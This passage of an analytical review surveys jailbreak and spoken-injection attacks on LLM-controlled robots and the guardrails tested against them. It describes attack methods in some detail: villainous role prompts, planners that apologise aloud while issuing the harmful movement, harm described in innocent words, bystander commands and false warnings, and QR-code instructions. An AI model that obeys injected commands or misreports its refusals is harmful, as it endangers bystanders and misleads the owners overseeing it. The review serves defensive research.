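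According to Huang and colleagues, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 90% to under 2.5%, but the people who built it ran the tests. RoboGuard can protect only people and objects that appear on the map, and only from dangers that the rules cover. It does not check who gave the command, so a stranger's request gets through if the plan breaks no rule. An owner may also be unable to install it. Robey writes that it is unclear how anyone could add a defence to a closed product such as the Go2.

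### Tests by other groups

Two studies from October 2026 tested RoboGuard independently, and it did considerably worse in both. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six safety checks on the same simulated household robot. It tested each check against five jailbreak methods, including RoboPAIR, using 300 unsafe instructions involving dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated house ended up in the dangerous state.

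In the household test, with GPT-4o as the planner and no safety check, RoboPAIR caused the hazard in 49.7% of cases. It had succeeded every time on the Jackal, which also used GPT-4o. The household test covered many more tasks and required the robot to complete them, which a planner can fail to do even when it doesn't refuse. RoboPAIR's 100% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a jailbroken robot would do damage.

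The table shows the results for three of the checks when they read only text. "Missed" means that the check never intervened.

| Safety check | What it reads | RoboPAIR attacks missed | Hazard caused by RoboPAIR | Hazard, average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The request | 14.8% | 9.7% | 20.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan | 40.6% | 22.8% | 21.2% |
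| EMBGuard | The request | 64.7% | 35.4% | 19.7% |
| EMBGuard | The plan | 34.6% | 21.5% | 19.6% |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 87.0% | 29.4% | 23.9% |

RoboGuard intervened in only 13% of the RoboPAIR cases, but the hazard rate was 20 percentage points lower than with no check, so its interventions cannot explain the whole difference. Some of the difference may come from the planner behaving differently between runs. If so, even the 29.4% figure makes RoboGuard look more effective than it was.

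The low figure for Llama Guard is surprising given what Robey and colleagues wrote about chatbot filters. The filter stopped most RoboPAIR attacks even though it read only the request and had no information about the room, probably because RoboPAIR's requests are elaborate and look suspicious. When the attack instead described the harmful act in innocent words, a technique from *BadRobot*, the same filter missed 67.2% of cases, and the hazard rate fell only from 32.4% to 24.8%. A filter that reads only the request is therefore much less effective against requests that sound ordinary, which are the ones that worried Robey and colleagues.

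In this test, giving a safety check the robot's camera image raised the average hazard rate, although the added context might be expected to help. The rate rose from 20.1% to 28.6% for Llama Guard applied to the request, and from 19.7% to 32.4% for EMBGuard. Wang and colleagues suggest that simply adding the image dilutes the signs of danger in the text. Their result is evidence against these particular ways of using a camera image, but it doesn't show that robots are safer when checks don't use one.

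The timing of a check matters too. A check on the plan can't begin until the planner has finished writing it. A check on each movement just before the robot makes it can draw on more information about the situation, but the robot may already have done part of the task by the time the check intervenes. Wang and colleagues also found that checks that call a language model add the most delay.

### Requests that mix safe and unsafe parts

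In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) tested RoboGuard on longer instructions that combine harmless chores with something dangerous. In one example, RoboGuard let the robot leave an oven on with its door open. SafePlan, another safety check, refused the entire instruction, including a harmless request to put an oven mitt on the counter.

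They traced RoboGuard's problem to the step where a language model turns the general rules into exact conditions. On long instructions, these conditions could be incomplete or wrong. Nothing checks them, so the program that compares the plan with the conditions can work perfectly and still approve a dangerous plan.

Mixed instructions matter for bystander attacks because a pipeline that transcribes speech may merge a stranger's words with the owner's request. The stranger then gets what they wanted if a check accepts the whole request, and can stop the robot from working if the check refuses all of it.

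Taheri and colleagues built a system, RuleGraph, that tries to carry out only the safe part. It works in four stages:

1. It splits the instruction into pieces and judges each one in light of the whole, so that it can also reject pieces that are dangerous only in combination.
2. It forms a goal from the pieces that remain.
3. For each relevant safety rule, it writes a plan that reaches the goal without breaking that rule.
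4. It merges the plans in stages, checking each result, until one plan satisfies every rule.

The planner must explain how each plan avoids harm, but RuleGraph hides the explanation from the model that judges the plan, so a persuasive explanation cannot offset a dangerous step.

No attack succeeded against RuleGraph, on RoboGuard's benchmark or on 97 mixed instructions that Taheri and colleagues wrote. Zero successes in 97 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. RuleGraph completed the safe part of 83.5% of the mixed instructions. It uses many more language-model calls than RoboGuard, so it would probably be slower. It judges whether each part of an instruction is dangerous, not who asked for it, so it would still carry out a harmless request added by a stranger.

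### Checking a plan against what the owner authorised

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a robot whose operator signs a mission in advance. Before the robot acts, a check compares the planned action with the signed mission and rejects any action outside it, even if it looks harmless.

The experiment also tested a newer planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It followed an injected change of mission in 11 trials (18.3%) and produced 12 more unauthorised actions when the attacks adapted to its behaviour. The gate rejected all 23 actions. With Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, five of the six kinds of attack got past the planner to the gate every time. The protection a robot gets from its planner evidently depends a great deal on the model used, which is another reason to be cautious about calling all such robots unaligned.

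This approach suits the bystander problem better than a list of dangers because it does not depend on how convincing the stranger is or how innocent the request sounds. But it works best when the operator knows the robot's task in advance, as on a security patrol. People who buy a household robot want to ask for things as they think of them. If the owner can change the mission by speaking, the robot again has to check that the speaker is the owner. The gate also can't help when a movement within the approved mission becomes dangerous because someone steps in front of the robot.

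### What happened after the disclosure

Robey and colleagues shared their findings with Nvidia, Clearpath Robotics, Unitree and leading AI companies before publishing them. They thank the three manufacturers for discussions. Wojcik wrote at the time that the university was working with the companies to improve their safety testing. The manufacturers did not reply when Choi asked for comment. None of these accounts mentions a fix to the Go2's voice mode.

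Unitree did respond publicly to a different problem in September 2025, after researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over its robots without speech. The company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. In the same article, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of a robot security company, complained that Unitree had ignored earlier disclosures. Unitree's statement shows that it can update its robots after a security report, but not whether it did so for the voice jailbreak.

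The later studies do not settle this either, because none of them repeated the spoken trials on a Go2. Wang and colleagues tested simulated robots with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 as planners, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. A current model might be better at predicting the result of a movement, and also at carrying out a harmful plan it had agreed to.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers are now applying text jailbreaks directly to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements within a single model. RoboGuard and RuleGraph both need a written plan to inspect, and a robot controlled this way may never produce one. Its developers would have to rely more on limits on its movements, such as a speed cap or a stop when something comes too close. Those limits would work the same way no matter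 who spoke.

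## What speech has done to other robots

The robot dog in the RoboPAIR trials took spoken orders through a phone. Other researchers have used speech against two robot arms, a simulated wheeled robot, a humanoid, and the same model of robot dog with a different planner. The last case is the only one where it is clear that words spoken nearby reached the robot through its own microphone, as a bystander's would. The news report of that test gives no success rate.

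### BadRobot's two arms

*BadRobot* appeared in July 2024, about three months before RoboPAIR, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published a revised version in 2025. The researchers wrote 277 harmful requests covering physical harm, privacy violations, pornography, fraud, illegal activity, hateful conduct and sabotage. They needed new ones because existing collections mostly contain requests for forbidden text from a chatbot, not for actions a robot arm could carry out.

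They then tried three ways of getting a planner to comply. The first gives the model a villainous role while keeping it in charge of the robot. The second exploits models that refuse in words but still issue the movement command. The third describes the movements that would cause the harm without naming the harm. A GPT model reworded the requests for the third method, though a person could do it too.

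Most of the tests ran on a computer with no robot arm attached. The researchers used five language models as planners and counted how often each one issued the harmful action.

| Planner | Plain request | Villainous role | Refusal in words only | Harm left unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
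| LLaVA-1.5 | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Yi-Vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

*BadRobot* describes these results as average increases of 194% to 216%, which would mean the success rate roughly tripled. The table shows that it roughly doubled, so the percentages seem to be the new rates as a share of the old ones.

Plain requests for sabotage succeeded between 54% and 79% of the time, depending on the model, so a saboteur often needed no jailbreak. Well-known chatbot jailbreaks lowered the success rate. The researchers collected 100 of them, in five types, and the average success rate for each type was between 1% and 14%, compared with 25% for asking without a jailbreak. The model would take on the role the jailbreak gave it and stop acting as a robot controller.

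The researchers also attacked four existing research systems in simulation. Three plan robot movements. The fourth, Visual Programming, edits and labels images, so the attack on it provides little evidence about physical harm.

The researchers added speech when they built a system around two real robot arms, a UR3e from Universal Robots and a myCobot 280 from Elephant Robotics. A speech recogniser turned the user's words into text for GPT-4 Turbo, and a synthesiser read out the reply. The researchers tried five requests from each of the seven categories with each method. On average, the arms carried out the equivalent of 24 of the 35 jailbroken requests (68.57%) and 8 of the 35 plain ones (22.85%).

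Those rates are very close to GPT-4 Turbo's rates on the computer, where the three methods averaged 71% and plain requests 25%. Adding speech recognition and a real arm apparently did little to lower the attacker's success rate. But the sample was small, and eight successes in 35 are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 40%.

The speaker acted as the user, but the system the researchers describe doesn't check who is speaking, so a stranger close enough to the microphone could probably have got the same results. However, the researchers assembled this system themselves, and a manufacturer might add a wake word or a voice check.

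The paper's ethics statement makes the risk sound lower than its experiments do. According to the statement, a real attack would require "expert-level physical access", a robot without basic safety monitoring, and something dangerous already within the robot's reach. It is hard to see why an attacker who only talks would need physical access. The third condition is more convincing, since an arm fixed to a bench can't fetch a knife from another room.

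### Refusing aloud while the arm moves

The second method depends on the format of a planner's replies. In the *BadRobot* system, each reply has one field for the sentence the robot will speak and another for the functions it will run. The model can put an apology in the first field and the harmful movement in the second. The software that controls the arm uses only the second field, so the robot makes the movement even though it apologises.

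Let S_L be 1 if the words are safe and 0 if they are not, and let S_A be the same for the actions. A robot counts as robust only if

S_L × S_A = 1

for every input. In this failure, S_L = 1 and S_A = 0.

The researchers think this happens because safety training consists mostly of ordinary language, which leaves models less practised at refusing in code. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training. The figures in the table also don't measure how often the split happens unprompted, because the researchers added an instruction that made it more likely. They did so because some models replied to a harmful request with only an apology.

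If a robot declines a stranger's request aloud but carries it out anyway, an owner who hears the refusal may reasonably relax and lose the few seconds in which they could have pressed the stop button.

One defence looks for mismatches between the model's words and its actions. On LLaVA-1.5 it lowered the success rate of this method from 36% to 21%. The success rate of requests that left the harm unnamed fell only from 60% to 58%, presumably because the model also agrees to those in words, so there is no mismatch to find. Further training on experience from a virtual environment lowered that rate to 49% but made the other two methods slightly more successful.

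### A synthetic voice and a simulated robot

In theory, the audio test in *RIPA*, Dorzhiev's June 2026 study, is closer to an attack by a bystander, but the experiment involved no person speaking and no microphone.

Dorzhiev used Google's speech synthesiser to make one recording of each of four messages, one harmless and three containing an attack. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribed each recording once. Dorzhiev then gave each transcript 30 times to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which controlled a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. An attack counted as successful if the robot headed for zone B instead of zone A, its original destination. Two attacks worked in all 30 runs. The third worked in 29, and the other run timed out.

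These 90 runs contain much less information than 90 separate attempts would. The transcripts never changed, and Dorzhiev used the setting that makes the model's output least random, so each set of 30 was close to the same run repeated. If the experiment really amounts to three observations, the calculation used for RoboPAIR gives a lower bound of

0.025^(1/3) ≈ 0.29.

Whether an attack worked depended on the model too. Dorzhiev also gave the attacks as text to five models, 100 times each. The most direct attack succeeded at least 99 times with three of the models, including DeepSeek, and never with the other two. Whisper had transcribed the spoken version of that attack almost perfectly, so the attack would probably have failed on those two models when spoken, too.

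The third attack is the one that Whisper garbled. Dorzhiev measured the damage with the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words dropped + words inserted) ÷ words in the original.

The transcript still named the new destination, despite a transcription error rate of 91.7%. Much of what had changed was punctuation, capital letters and special markers, so the result is weaker evidence about mumbling or a noisy room than the percentage suggests. The garbling may even have helped the attack, perhaps because the message looked more like an ordinary order without the markers. As text, the attack worked on DeepSeek in 61 of 100 runs, and another 15 timed out.

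Each attack recording contained both the original order and the instruction to override it, in the same voice, so the test can't show whether a stranger could override an order the owner had already given. It also doesn't measure refusal, since no model should refuse to drive to zone B.

Dorzhiev built a filter to block such attacks. Its most useful rule rejects any message that names both zones, so it relies on both orders arriving in one message. The rule would presumably also block a command from an owner who changed their mind mid-sentence. The filter wrongly blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but each named only one zone.

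### The humanoid that struck a mannequin

The best-known demonstration took place in Shanghai in late 2025, at the hacking contest GEEKCON. Fanatical Futurist's blog post *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that Qu and Xu Zikai of the security company DARKNAVY took control of a Unitree humanoid priced at about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) by exploiting a flaw in its built-in AI agent. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* relays a report that they used "nothing more than spoken commands". Within minutes, they also controlled a second robot. The researchers then issued a hostile command, and a robot walked up to a mannequin on the stage and hit it.

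Speech plays a smaller part in other accounts. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* says attackers could use "voice commands or wireless links". The organisers' page, GEEKCON (2025), lists the entry as a remote hijacking that used several unknown vulnerabilities, and does not mention voice. The page also shows that DARKNAVY founded and organises GEEKCON, so the award Qu and Xu received there is not independent confirmation of what they did.

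At the Chaos Communication Congress that December, DARKNAVY's researchers presented the spoken jailbreak as a way into the robot's computer. They probably made the robot hit the mannequin through the control they had gained, not by getting its planner to accept a command to hit something. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that anyone can make the robot hit a person just by telling it to.

It is unclear from Qu's summary of the talk and heise's report whether the speaker needed prior access, such as someone first switching on a voice mode or connecting to the robot's app. By default, people operate the Unitree G1 with an app or a handheld remote, so it may not respond to everyone who walks past. DARKNAVY's researchers also spent a long time taking the robot's hardware and software apart, which a passer-by could not have done to find the flaw. Once someone else had found it, a passer-by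 might only have needed to repeat a sentence.

Being hit by one of these robots would be serious, whatever the cause. Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company, and also mentioned a four-legged robot that slammed into children at a Beijing conference in August 2025. Qiao's article does not link either accident to speech or an attacker.

### A robot dog that took orders from the room

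In August 2026, a group called BT6 demonstrated attacks on a real Unitree Go2 robot dog at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Antipov (2026) says in a Russian news report, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, that the group used only the dog's standard camera and microphone for these attacks, and did not hack its controller, steal credentials or change its software.

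In one test, the microphone picked up phrases spoken near the robot dog. The system treated them as part of its context and could then switch to more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the dog's behaviour before, during and after the speech. Of these experiments, this one came closest to an attack by a bystander, because the person speaking needed neither the owner's phone nor a loudspeaker.

The headline, roughly "Hack? No, they just talked, and the Unitree robot dog attacked a person", overstates what the article reports. The instruction to run at a person and jump came from a QR code held up to the camera. Antipov says that the dog's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. The article reports "more aggressive" behaviour in response to speech, but doesn't describe what the dog did or give the speaker's distance or the number of failed attempts.

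BT6 used two versions of Google's planner, Gemini Robotics-ER. The Go2's factory voice mode used an OpenAI model in 2024, so BT6 had probably connected Google's planner itself, and an unmodified Go2 might not behave the same way. But Google also offers the planner to other robot developers. Any who stream a room's sound into it without checking who is talking may be building the same weakness into their robots.

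BT6 sorted the failures into three groups. An outside instruction may make the robot move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety rules. The robot may take commands from an attacker instead of its operator. Or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later orders because of something it heard earlier. The third is especially worrying for an owner, who would expect the robot to stop when told to.

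The group also examined the Go2's software and found a built-in skill whose name refers to attacking people, along with a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. In 2024, Robey and colleagues got the dog's planner to call a function that turns off obstacle avoidance. If it is the same one, Unitree had left it in place for almost two years.

The table compares the position of the speaker in each case.

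| Case | Who spoke | Into what | Could a bystander have stood there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadRobot*, real arms | Someone acting as the user | A speech recogniser connected to GPT-4 Turbo | Probably, if close enough to the microphone |
| *RIPA*, audio test | A speech synthesiser | An audio file | No, because the robot and its surroundings were simulated |
| DARKNAVY at GEEKCON | Reportedly the researchers | The humanoid's built-in AI agent | Possibly, but it is unclear what access they had first |
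| BT6 at Black Hat | Someone near the robot | The dog's own microphone | Apparently yes |

### Getting in without speaking

A bystander may be able to hijack a robot without speaking. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes research led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie, which found that words on a sign or poster can hijack a robot's decisions when it reads them through its camera and treats them as instructions. Putting up a sign takes hardly more preparation than speaking, and whoever put it up can be elsewhere when the robot reads it. Newer models are still vulnerable to visual tricks. Antipov reported in November 2026 that even the most cautious of the five AI systems in a test called RoboSpoof could not fully resist them.

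Other attacks use radio and bypass the language model. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that an attacker could use Bluetooth to take complete control of four Unitree models, the Go2, B2, G1 and H1. An infected robot could also automatically find and infect others within range, according to IEEE Spectrum. Unitree promised in September 2025 to fix the flaw. DARKNAVY found a separate weakness in the radio link between the G1 and its handheld remote. In a recorded demonstration, its researchers steered someone else's G1 without having touched it or known its pairing password. According to heise, Unitree told them that it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware, which would leave existing robots exposed.

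The security researcher Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth takeover on 27 August 2026, this time of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that Unitree lists as a separate model. It gave him full control of the computer that handles the robot's movement. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says he did this "without pairing and without a password", which makes it sound as if anyone nearby could have done the same.

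The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the attacker also needed a secret key belonging to the particular robot. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, because it did not check whether the account owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July 2026, so this route has since required either an account linked to the target robot or a key the attacker already has.

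That change blocks Laflamme's original demonstration, but the flaws in the robot's own software may remain. When The Hacker News wrote about them on 28 August, it could not confirm whether any software version fixed them or whether they affected other Unitree robots. Laflamme tested the attack's spread with only two G1s in a single room.

These radio attacks require technical skill and some equipment, so a bystander with only a voice could not carry them out. An equipped attacker may prefer them to speech, because nobody in the room hears a radio signal and there is no planner to jailbreak. They would also work on a robot that recognised its owner's voice perfectly, since the commands would bypass the microphone.

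## Whether a stranger needs a jailbreak at all

A radio attack avoids a planner's refusals by bypassing the planner, but a stranger can also avoid them by saying something the planner has no reason to refuse. A visitor might tell a household robot to carry a parcel out to the porch, or warn it of a danger that doesn't exist. Neither requires a jailbreak, because a robot that refused such orders or ignored such warnings would be of little use to its owner.

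There is fairly good evidence, nearly all of it from simulations, that ordinary words can make a robot waste time or go to the wrong place. There is much less evidence that ordinary words can get anyone hurt.

### Harmless-sounding orders

The attacks in *RIPA* only sent a simulated robot to the wrong place. Refusal training would not catch this, but the attacks still had to override an order the robot already had.

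*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tested whether models act on a bystander's ordinary commands, with no trick in them. In each of 400 cases, a synthetic voice playing the wearer of a device set the scene. After a 0.6-second pause, a different voice, processed to sound further away, gave a command that matched one of ten software tools. The correct response was to stay silent. The best of six models at this stayed silent 14% of the time, and it picked the right tool for its own wearer only 53% of the time. Step-Audio-R1.1 picked the right tool for its wearer in 96% of cases but stayed silent for the bystander in 1%.

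A model that responded when it should have stayed silent did not necessarily carry out the command, because it could also reply in words or choose the wrong tool. The test also involved no robots. But it shows that a change of voice and distance did little to stop these models from responding.

A planner could still protect people by detecting when an ordinary request would be dangerous in the circumstances, but the planners in the RoboPAIR trials often failed to do this. Lindahl (2025) wrote in a Carnegie Mellon University news report that every model in one study of robot control had approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. That finding does not show how often models approve such commands, and the newest models seem much better at detecting the danger.

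*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested current models by having them control a simulated household robot in 100 episodes about safety. In one, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it. The robot passes only if it moves the cup out of the child's reach. The six newest commercial models each passed between 70% and 86% of the episodes. GPT-4o, the planner in the Jackal trials, passed 22%, partly because it often wrote a reply without calling the function that makes the robot speak. The most common failure was trying to deal with an emergency the robot couldn't handle instead of getting help from an adult in the house, so the pass rates don't only measure whether models refuse dangerous requests.

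This weakens the case that ordinary orders are enough to injure someone, but it helps much less with orders that are wrong only because of who gives them. A planner can detect from an image that a child is about to drink wine, but the image doesn't show whether the person asking it to open the back door has the right to ask.

### A false warning in the transcript

In April 2026, Steinberg and Gal ran the most thorough test of false warnings. They simulated a household robot whose planner was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, or one of two open models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. At each step, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, the conversation so far, and a log of what the robot had supposedly heard. It then chose one of 25 actions. The attacker could add a few words to the log.

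The "audio" was text labelled as a transcript. Steinberg and Gal argue that speech recognisers transcribe short, common words almost perfectly, which is plausible for someone speaking clearly nearby, but they did not test this with actual sound.

The researchers wrote 15 warnings in English and Chinese, some ordering the robot to stop and the rest reporting a danger. They tested these with seven versions of the robot's standing instructions. The paper calls all seven "defenses", but one is the ordinary version, which treats sound as trustworthy. The table gives the average across the four models for the five most effective warnings. "Disrupted" includes stopping, alerting a person, and acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the task.

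| What the prompt told the robot to do about sound | Stopped | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it (no defence) | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check warnings against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Slow down and alert the operator instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Distrust all of it | 11.7% | 40.9% |
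| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The 67.6% figure applies to an attacker who already knows which warnings work. Across all 15 warnings, the undefended models stopped in 9.6% to 40.4% of trials, depending on the model. Without a warning, they stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials, so the warnings caused the stops.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Telling InternVL3.5 to check warnings against the camera image raised its stopping rate from 45% to 71%, while the same instruction lowered Gemini's from 71% to 13%. A robot maker therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one planner will work on another.

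Separating the owner's orders from the sounds of the room helped more consistently. The models stopped in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials when the owner's instructions arrived as typed text, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% when both the instructions and the room's sounds arrived in the audio log. These figures are lower than those in the table because they cover all the warnings and prompts. The drawback is that owners would have to type their instructions, and people buy these robots so that they can talk to them.

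Steinberg and Gal also tested four-turn conversations. The undefended models stopped on 24.2% to 87.0% of the turns that contained a warning, and Qwen stopped most often. Steinberg and Gal compare Qwen's 87.0% with 28.2% for single decisions and conclude that earlier warnings prime a model to stop. The choice of warnings may explain much of that increase, because Qwen stopped for the five most effective warnings 84% of the time in a single decision.

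### Stopping less, stalling more

When instructed to distrust sound, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials. In another 88%, it acknowledged the warning, typically adding that it would not act on it, and did nothing else that turn. Qwen was therefore disrupted in 98% of trials, although an owner who counted only the stops would think the defence had worked.

The 98% overstates the attack's effect, though. Steinberg and Gal report an increase of 31.5 percentage points over trials with no warning, which implies that Qwen wasted about two thirds of its turns with this prompt even when nobody was attacking. But elsewhere they also report that Qwen's disruption rate without an attack never exceeded 59.8%, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

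The measure also counts very different events the same way. A robot that acknowledges a warning loses one turn, so a stranger would have to keep talking to delay it for long. A robot that slows down and alerts its operator may be doing what its prompt specified, but the alert still counts as a disruption.

### Whether the robot would still hear a real alarm

An instruction that makes a robot ignore false warnings ought to make it ignore true ones as well. If the robot has only the words w to go on, and everything else it receives is the same, then

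P(stop | w, real danger) = P(stop | w, no danger).

Any change to the prompt that lowers one side lowers the other by the same amount. A defence can separate the two only by using information other than the words, such as camera images, temperature readings or the speaker's identity.

The argument is sound, but the experiment does not show how large the loss is. Steinberg and Gal report that when they told the models to distrust sound, response to genuine hazards fell below 7% on all four, and to 0.6% on GPT-5 Nano. The paper does not define "response" or give baseline rates for the four models without this instruction. Its only other figures, 1.6% for Qwen and zero for a version of Qwen without its refusal training, come from trials with no attack. If the 1.6% describes the undefended robot, Qwen rarely responded to real hazards even without the defence, which could then have lowered its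 response rate by at most 1.6 percentage points.

The results for individual warnings suggest that this could also be true of the other models. When the owner's and attacker's words were in the same audio log, the eight orders to stop made the models stop an average of 27% of the time across all seven prompts, while the seven reports of a danger did so 5% of the time. Someone who tells such a robot what is wrong, without also telling it to stop, may therefore fail to stop it.

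The reports of danger caused some disruption in 39% of trials. Some of those responses may have been sensible, since fetching a person can be a better response to a hazard than stopping. If "hazard response" counts only stops, it leaves those cases out. To measure the trade-off properly, researchers would have to stage real and false dangers with identical warnings, decide beforehand what counts as a good response to each, and report the results with and without every defence.

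### Taking the safety training out

One of Steinberg and Gal's experiments suggests that something other than safety alignment causes their attack's effect, although they describe the attack as turning a model's safety alignment into a weapon. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) repeats their description.

One test compared Qwen with a modified version that lacked the internal patterns associated with refusing harmful requests. If safety training had been making the robot stop, the modified model should have stopped much less often, but it stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original.

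Refusal training therefore did not cause the stops, at least in Qwen. Steinberg and Gal attribute them to the model's general habit of following instructions, which safety training reinforces but does not create. Orders to stop had more effect than reports of danger, which fits that explanation, because a model reasoning mainly about safety would have less reason to favor the order.

The experiment did not test other kinds of safety training. Refusing a harmful request and stopping for a warning are different behaviours, so removing the first may leave the second intact. The modified model also stopped, stalled or raised an alarm in 65% to 95% of the trials that contained no warning, under most of the prompts, which is too often for a usable household robot.

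If obedience is the cause, a false warning works much like an unauthorised command. More refusal training would not prevent it, and removing refusal training would weaken protection against jailbreaks without any benefit.

### Why not just pull the plug?

Steinberg and Gal accept in their note on ethics that an attacker near a robot could unplug it or block its path. They reply that the attack is still worth knowing about, mainly because it shows robot makers what they need to defend. A stronger answer is that some of the attackers they consider need not be in the room. These attackers could play a warning through a phone or public-address system, or reach a whole fleet of robots by compromising a transcription service.

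More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes, according to Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*. Spooky does not connect the failure to sound.

The objection doesn't hold for fleets that could be attacked remotely, but a remote attacker needs equipment or network access and so isn't a bystander. For a guest in someone's living room, the objection mostly stands. Speech has a few advantages over pulling the plug: it can reach a robot behind a barrier, several robots may hear it at once, and a false warning is easy to pass off as an honest mistake. These advantages matter more in a warehouse or a hospital than at home.

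### Lost time and injury

Steinberg and Gal measured lost service, not injury, but a robot that stops can still hurt someone. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* points out that a robot that stalls or acts late may collide with something or drop what it is carrying. A robot that freezes while helping someone out of a chair could leave them without support.

Cutting the power to most factory machinery is safe because the machine comes to rest. But Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone. In their test cell, a stop signal instead commanded a Unitree G1 EDU to stand still and keep its balance. They could assess the safety equipment around the robot by established methods, but not the robot's own reaction, because its balance depends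 on software that nobody has certified for the purpose. ISO, the international standards body, listed its safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots as a committee draft in June 2026.

The danger of a false warning therefore depends on what "stop" does in a particular robot. In Steinberg and Gal's simulation, "stop" was one of the 25 actions a model could choose, and there was no physical robot that could fall over. None of the experiments shows a person being hurt because a robot believed a stranger's false warning.

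Steinberg and Gal suggest that false alerts could lead to injury more slowly, if people hear so many that they begin to ignore real ones. They did not test this, but it would make the robot's calls for help less useful when someone needed them.

### Letting anyone stop the robot

People other than the owner have good reasons to stop a machine. A pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, for example, may need it to stop and has no time to register their voice first. In *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (2026), 124 people answered questions about spoken commands for self-driving vehicles and clearly preferred an order to stop.

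A simple calculation shows why a robot should often obey such an order even when it is probably false. Suppose that carrying on costs H if the danger is real, and that a needless stop costs D. If p is the chance that the warning is true, stopping is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D ÷ (H + D).

If an injury is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop for any warning with more than a 1% chance of being true. This rule makes the robot easy to fool, and its designer can reduce the damage mainly by making needless stops less harmful, so that the robot stops gently and gets back to work quickly.

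Orders that start something call for more caution. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, calculate how sure a voice agent should be that an authorised person wants an action before it acts without asking:

p ≥ 1 − κ ÷ (G + C).

Here p is the chance that such a person really wants the action, G is the benefit of getting it right, C is the harm from getting it wrong, and κ is the bother of being asked. With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, the agent needs to be 85% sure when C = 1, and 97% sure when C = 10. The formula assumes that asking settles the matter, which won't hold if the stranger answers.

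Two recent prototypes treat stopping differently from other actions. One, described in *AVD* (2026), is a wheelchair that a remote operator can drive. Its safety monitor can stop the chair but cannot start or steer it. If a robot treated strangers' voices the same way, a false warning could at worst stop it.

*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) added a separate detector for spoken stop commands to a wheelchair-mounted arm. The detector runs on a local computer and signals the arm's controller directly, so stopping doesn't depend on the language model, which might produce only an objection or an acknowledgement. The arm stopped for all 20 commands, typically about a fifth of a second after the speaker finished. Twenty successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%, and lab members, not wheelchair users, ran the tests.

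Xiao and Cossovich note that the microphone picks up caregivers as easily as the user, and their stop detector doesn't check who is speaking. So a visitor could presumably interrupt the arm as often as they liked. That would be maddening for someone trying to drink, but probably better than having the arm keep moving towards their face after somebody has told it to stop.

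## Whether a machine can tell who is speaking and who may command it

A robot can stop for any voice without knowing who is speaking, but before it obeys most other orders, it has to answer four questions: whether the speaker was addressing it, who the speaker is, whether the voice comes from a living person or a loudspeaker, and whether that person may order this action. Answering one does not answer the others. If a dinner guest calls a robot by name and tells it to bring the post from the owner's desk, the guest is plainly addressing the robot in a live voice. The robot might even recognise the guest from an earlier visit, but it still needs a rule about whether guests may send it to the owner's desk.

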